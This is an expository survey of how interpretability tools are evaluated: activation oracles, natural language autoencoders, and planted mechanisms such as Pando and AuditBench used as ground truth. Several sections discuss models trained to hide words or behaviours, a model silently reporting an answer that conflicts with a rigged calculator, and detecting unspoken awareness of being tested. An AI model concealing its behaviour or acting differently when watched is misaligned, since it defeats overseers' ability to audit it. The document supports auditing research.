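An interpreter trained on the model under suspicion may also learn to omit what that model hides. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained on the original model, on a model that hides the word in question, and on a model that hides a different word. It describes blind spots for particular concepts in the oracles trained on models that hide a word. If an oracle has learned to omit the hidden word, its failure to mention that word is no evidence that the model isn't hiding it.

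### What reconstruction rewards

An autoencoder's training begins with text, so it may not avoid the problem of guessing, even though its reference is the activation and not a fact about the world. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 short passages and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations, so at that stage its descriptions imitated Claude's guesses about how a model would process the text.

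Reinforcement learning then rewarded better reconstructions. The usual measure is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8. The two copies didn't seem to be using a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

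A high score means that the description contains enough information to locate the activation, but Šekrst and Geld explain why this doesn't make every claim in the description true. Suppose a description contains two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second claim explains what the activation does. If we replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstructor might do almost as well, because the first claim already locates the activation. The score depends on how far the new words move the reconstructed vector, whether or not they are true.

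Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help find false claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. The pattern was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Losing a false claim related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text's subject, and that losing true claims hurts more because they tend to be the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasons.

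### The right activation, the wrong account

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor turned each of several competing descriptions into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. This gives the autoencoder an advantage over a human reader, who never sees the activation.

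The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model rewrite the description so that one, two or four claims were false. One rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. The original won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these rewrites, depending on how many claims were changed. With one changed claim, it won 60%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

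The reconstructor responded more to a description's wording than to its truth. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false description that kept the original wording could therefore score better than an accurate paraphrase.

Denamganaï tested only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. The reconstructor might do better or worse on claims about what the model is planning, but those can't be checked against a transcript.

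### Unsupported details

The experiment also assumes that the original description is true, but it may often be false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. In four published autoencoders, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, with the highest figure for Qwen2.5-7B. If many claims in Denamganaï's original descriptions were false, some comparisons were between two false claims. That would pull the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor were good at recognising true claims.

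When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, readers could answer more questions about the source text from the descriptions as training progressed, but the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in autoencoders for Claude models, so the increase may depend on the models or on how researchers count such claims.

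One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they may have helped the reconstructor by showing that a full name had just appeared and roughly how that name ended.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a blind spot in the reward. Suppose several activations are compatible with a description, and the reconstructor has to answer with a single vector $u$. All the vectors have length 1, so the expected squared distance is

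$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu^{\top}u,$$

where $H$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the average of the compatible activations. The best possible result, $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, depends only on the length of that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the expected loss is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero. The loss is still 2, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative description.

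Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses them to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the description "horizontal" helps the reconstructor infer that the original pointed right. Training rewards the verbalizer for how much its description helps across many noise levels.

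| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes the descriptions more reliable without making them much less useful, but most claims are still unsupported. The measure checks claims against the source text, so a correct claim about the model's plans could count as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it, and a plain summary of the input would get a perfect score. Lek and colleagues decided against rewarding agreement with the source text because it would draw descriptions away from what can be learned from the activation alone.

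### Descriptions as leads in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several tokens, treat those themes as hypotheses and test them by other means. They don't recommend taking individual claims at face value.

Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. A person who read only the line could make the same guess. The researchers therefore replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line then ended in "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence about the model than the description alone, although the edit may only have promoted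 the word "mouse". Their experiment with rewarded and penalised numbers avoids that objection, because the edit did not include the answer it produced.

In another case, the correct answer to a calculation was 491, but the researchers had rigged Opus's calculator to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced which internal features contributed to the reply and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus read the problem.

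Autoencoders have also helped automated auditors find the cause of a planted behaviour without access to the training data, though the same kind of tool did not help predictors with odd behaviour in real conversations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around three auditing tasks: uncovering hidden knowledge, noticing that a hint had misled the model, and detecting a fabrication the model didn't disclose. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them.

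Descriptions of activations are hardest to check when they are used to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned a test.

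Some of these descriptions may reflect only that the input looks like an exam. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, but it also changed the text, so a reader without access to the activations might have noticed the same difference.

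Steering is a better control because the prompts stay the same. On all six evaluations tested, steering the activations towards awareness of being tested raised the measure and steering them away lowered it, so the descriptions depended on the model's internal state. Whether that state is a suspicion is less clear, because the steering direction came from comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with one that didn't. That direction could represent the topic of testing as easily as a belief about the current conversation.

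## Can planted mechanisms supply an independent reference?

Steering can't settle whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody knows for certain what the model's activations represent. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known behaviour or rule, called a *planted mechanism*, into a model and checking whether an interpretability method finds it. The planted mechanism then serves as a reference that doesn't depend on the model's descriptions of itself. Researchers can also use such models to grade faithfulness metrics, since a good metric should score an interpretation that matches the planted mechanism above one that doesn't.

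### Labels decided by a coin toss

A model may not use a clue planted in its training data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a collection of X-rays in which the images from a cancer centre carry a small timestamp. A model could predict cancer from the timestamp or from the medical signs, so if an attribution map doesn't highlight the timestamp, we can't tell whether the map is wrong.

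Zhou and colleagues therefore make the other features useless. They keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the clue according to the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the clue can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^{*} = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

When $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin tosses, and a model that doesn't use the clue should get about 50% on new images. A model that gets 95% must rely almost entirely on the clue, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the region where the clue can appear. This holds even for images without the clue, because a model can use its absence as evidence for the other class.

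Researchers trained 100 classifiers to tell apart similar species of birds, using clues such as a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. For the classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy, the best attribution method was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution on the right region, compared with 40% if the attribution had been spread evenly over the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

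Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Because the labels were random, it could only do this by using the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the network's attention weights, the numbers that control how much it draws on each position. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which words mattered, though they may still describe a real step in the computation. This network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the position of "beer" could carry information about the "the" in front of it.

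### A network with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that designing the data doesn't guarantee which features a trained model will use. One of their networks reached 100% accuracy on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, but used only those at the edge. The objection applies only partly to the coin-toss method, which guarantees that the model's reason lies within the marked region, so attribution outside the region is wrong. But the model may not use the whole region, so an attribution map that leaves part of it blank may be right.

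Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they would know exactly what it uses. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour, and every pixel of those colours matters equally.

They used this network to grade the perturbation metrics that researchers normally use to grade attribution methods. For each metric, they ranked the attribution methods by that metric and by agreement with the known answer, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might react to a picture with missing pixels.

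| Metric | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add pixels in order of attribution | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove pixels in order of attribution | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: compare summed scores with the change in output | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, the insertion metric's ranking was unrelated to the true one. The drop in correlations depends on how erratic Zhang and colleagues made that network, so it could be larger or smaller for trained models. The first column shows that insertion's correlation was only 0.42 even when unfamiliar colours had no effect, so unfamiliar inputs can't be its only problem.

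The attribution method Integrated Gradients, which measures changes relative to a blank image, passed the researchers' threshold when the blank image had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was pure black. For an ordinary model, nobody knows which blank image is right.

### Known answers can still favour a method

A planted mechanism supplies an answer, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a feature's contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 models that are sums of separate terms, such as

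$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

The value of each term is its exact contribution to the output. All five attribution methods tested made larger errors as the models gained features and interactions between them. SHAP did best of the five.

However, SHAP had a built-in advantage. In a model of this kind, the Shapley values for each group of interacting features add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back and compare the sums, so exact Shapley values would always score perfectly. SHAP's errors presumably come from its approximations. The comparison is a fair test of the other methods and of SHAP's approximations, but it can't show that Shapley values are the right definition of a contribution.

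The same study tested whether agreement with a model's output indicates faithfulness. Each method's contribution scores add up to an estimate of the output, so the researchers could check whether methods with more accurate estimates also had more accurate scores. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of dataset and model, so an accurate estimate of the output did not reliably indicate accurate scores.

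### Berlin or London

Written explanations are harder to grade this way because they can take many forms. For attribution scores, researchers can measure a metric's diagnosticity by pairing a real attribution with a random one, but random text is not an explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead uses pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons.

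Suppose one edit makes a model treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another makes it treat London as the capital. Both edited models should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. The reverse is true of "No, because London is the capital of France." Both explanations support the same answer, so a metric can't tell them apart by checking which answer they support.

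Let $\bar{M}$ be one of the edited models, $\bar{\varepsilon}$ the explanation that fits it, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ the explanation that fits the other model. The diagnosticity of a metric $\mathcal{F}$ over a set $Z$ of such pairs is

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon},\,\tilde{\varepsilon})\in Z}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}) > \mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon})\right],$$

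where the bracket counts 1 if the metric gives the fitting explanation a higher score and 0 otherwise. A metric that picked at random would get 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks of this kind. In one, a model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it remains two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. They usually edited a model by supplying the new facts in its prompt, and they used prepared explanations because a model's own explanation might not mention the edit. They then graded the main tests of stated reasoning on two models, for a total of eight measurements per test:

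| Test of the chain of thought | Lowest diagnosticity | Highest diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Add mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.318 | 0.939 |

No test was significantly better than 0.5 on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with significant results in five of the eight measurements, but its best score was only 0.609. The scores of some other tests depended heavily on the model. On the fact-checking task, replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.280 for Gemma-2-9B.

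The word-insertion test scored 0 throughout, and simulatability never exceeded 0.077. These metrics usually give both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, so the low results don't mean that they scored the wrong explanation higher. The dots test's result for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in the answer's probability instead of only whether the answer changed. Some of that increase reflects fewer ties, but a metric that can't separate the two explanations is of little use in choosing between them.

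The study's weak point is that the edits may not have worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava compared the explanations' *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. If an edit succeeded, the fitting explanation should have the lower perplexity. This was nearly always the case on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's scores on analogies, 0.939 for one model and 0.318 for the other, are therefore very hard to interpret.

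Perplexity is also calculated from the model's own output probabilities, so the check partly restores the dependence that planting was meant to remove. If the prompt states that Berlin is the capital of France, an explanation that repeats this claim will have low perplexity, whether or not the model used the claim to reach its answer.

### Decision trees in a language model

*Pando* trains a rule into each model and also controls the model's statements about that rule. Its 720 models are copies of Gemma-2-2B trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each decision is based on ten fields, such as brand, colour and price, but the correct answer is set by a random decision tree that uses only one to four of them. The researchers kept only the models that matched their assigned tree on more than 95% of test cases.

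They trained a third of the models to give only a decision, a third to add a reason that names the fields the tree uses, and a third to add a reason based on entirely different fields. An auditor built from two language models saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted that model's decisions on 90 other cases. The auditor sometimes also received either the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The table shows the percentage of decisions the auditor predicted correctly.

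| What the auditor received | No reasons trained | Faithful reasons | Unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, a modified gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

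The model's reasons helped more than any tool when they were faithful. When they were absent or false, the two gradient methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably improve them.

The known trees also helped explain why. For 80 of the car models, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the tree. Tree membership accounted for about 56% of the variation for RelP, 19% for gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was involved, so they reflected the task more than the model's decision.

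A simple program with no language model and no access to the model's internals scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about the same as gradients, one of the two tools that worked. The program assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as gradients did, but an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have that knowledge.

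The ground truth in *Pando* is also limited to which fields and thresholds determine a model's output. Training a model to behave like a decision tree doesn't mean that it computes its answer by following one, and *Pando* doesn't claim that it does. For the hand-set network in *AttributionLab*, by contrast, the computation itself is known.

### Published findings as a substitute

An alternative to planting a mechanism is to test an automated system on a circuit that human experts have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used this kind of reference and found several problems with it.

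Some of the published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. One paper described an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, as attending to the previous token. Across 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A system that disagreed with the published label might therefore be right.

Agreement can be just as misleading, because the system may have recalled or guessed the published answer. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the system, could list the components of GPT-2's circuit for names and their functions from memory. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so the problem would have been easy to miss. On another task, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one without running experiments.

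The researchers tested whether the system used its experimental results by mixing the results for the names task with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the system wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the system supplied the missing information from memory or because the real pattern was still detectable.

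They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's output. For heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, they define the distance

$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

JSD measures how much the output probabilities change after a swap. The first term measures the change from swapping the weights that determine which positions a head reads from, and the second measures the change from swapping the weights that determine what it passes on. A good grouping should place heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The researchers measure this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1.

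Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The automated system's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts' scores. The reference is again the model's output, but the test is a fair experiment because a bad grouping can fail it. It doesn't check the descriptions, though, so a correct group gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong. A grouping recalled from memory can also pass. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

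### Checking that the behaviour is there

A newly planted mechanism avoids the memory problem, since no published paper can have described it. But researchers have to confirm that the planting worked. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Their makers trained them not to disclose these behaviours, because a model that discloses its behaviour freely is trivial to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and show it much more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did.

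If an interpretability tool had found nothing in one of the other six, it might have been right. This check can fairly use the models' outputs as a reference because it tests whether a model behaves in a certain way. The perplexity check on edited models is less secure because it uses outputs to establish *why* a model gives its answer.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to this work is that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection by comparing 33 models trained on narrow behaviours with the originals. An automated investigator could identify the purpose of the training from the difference in activations, even on unrelated text. According to the paper, these signals are artificially strong, since ordinary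 training has many goals at once and should leave weaker, more scattered traces. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the narrow training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Differences between the versions should therefore reflect the training method more than the quirk's strength.

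An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. It averaged 16.3% when they trained new models to imitate the replies of models with quirks. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' success twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

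Evidence also suggests that planting a behaviour can make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged them. They chatted less well than the original model, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with the same rules using a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also revealed more about the quirk in models with better general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

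*Pando* presents its findings as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, on the grounds that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work on anything harder. This holds only if the planted rules are easier to find than natural ones. If training damaged the models in ways that obscured the rules, the logit lens might do better on an undamaged model with a more complicated rule.

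But the pattern isn't consistent. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. A tool similar to the logit lens picked up more of this bias in models with better medical accuracy. For a bias about women and rheumatoid arthritis, it picked up less in models that were better at chat. All of these results are correlations, so something else about the training may have affected both the models' abilities and the tool's success.

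Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several versions of the same behaviour, planted by different methods and matched for strength. Finding every version would be stronger evidence that a tool works on natural behaviours. Even so, their most realistic models learned the planted behaviours in a single stage of training, from data chosen or written for the purpose, and had only about a billion parameters.
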